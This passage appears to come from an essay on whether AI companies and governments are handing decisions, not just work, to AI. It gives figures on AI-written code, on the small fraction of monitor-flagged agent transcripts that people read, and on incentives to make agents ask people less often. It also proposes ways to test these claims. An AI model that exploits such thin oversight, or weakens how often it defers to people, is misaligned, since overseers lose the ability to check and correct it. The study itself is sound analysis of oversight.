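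Among institutions, AI companies publish some of the most detailed figures on how much work they hand over to AI. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new assessors, want governments to make AI companies report this. They distinguish between the work itself, the review of that work, and decisions about what to do. Most of the work itself has already passed to AI. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of agents' work for each day of human work.

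Safety review has largely passed to AI as well. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. These figures cover only the monitoring for harmful behaviour, and staff also see what agents produce while doing their own work.

Of the work involved in AI development, decision-making has shifted least to AI. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026, although its own models made the ratings. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues interpret this to mean that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. Their more detailed account doesn't support that, because it says that people still set the overall direction and senior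 staff still decide whether to train or release a model. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, but a person chose the topic.

The pressure to hand decisions to agents grows as they take over the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on work that agents can do ten times faster and 20 on people's decisions. If agents do the work, the project takes 28 days. If they also make half of the decisions, ten times faster, it takes 19. Handing over those decisions saves 9 days, which is 9 per cent of the original project but 32 per cent of the faster one. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person, so the company has a strong reason to have Claude ask people less often.

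Two government cases show how hard it can be to tell whether a person or an AI is making decisions. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement and said it would take over decisions on public tenders. Rama remained legally responsible for it. Earlier that year the US government announced a trial in which companies would use AI to review requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money saved. If clinicians nearly always accept the software's recommendation to refuse, the software is in effect making the decisions.

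### What would count against the claim

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money these systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. Legal complexity is a poor measure because laws were growing more complex long before AI. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that when organisations make AI easier to deploy without strengthening the limits on its authority, machines will start a growing share of decisions and people will intervene less. Researchers could check this in software operations by counting how many changes AI tools start and how often people override them.

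People might override an AI less often because it is getting better or because they are checking its work less carefully. Planting mistakes to see whether people catch them would help to show which. If agents did nearly all the work at AI companies for several years while people still chose the projects, caught planted mistakes and sometimes refused releases that the agents recommended, that would be good evidence that handing over tasks does not lead to handing over decisions.

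Premise 3 would look doubtful if banks or hospitals that kept people in charge of important decisions retained their customers and staff just as well as those that did not. Premises 1 and 4 will take longer to test, because they concern how governments treat people they no longer need. The best early evidence may come from countries where wage taxes become a much smaller share of government revenue. If those governments still held fair elections, paid for schools and passed laws that the largest AI companies had lobbied against, the argument would be seriously weakened.
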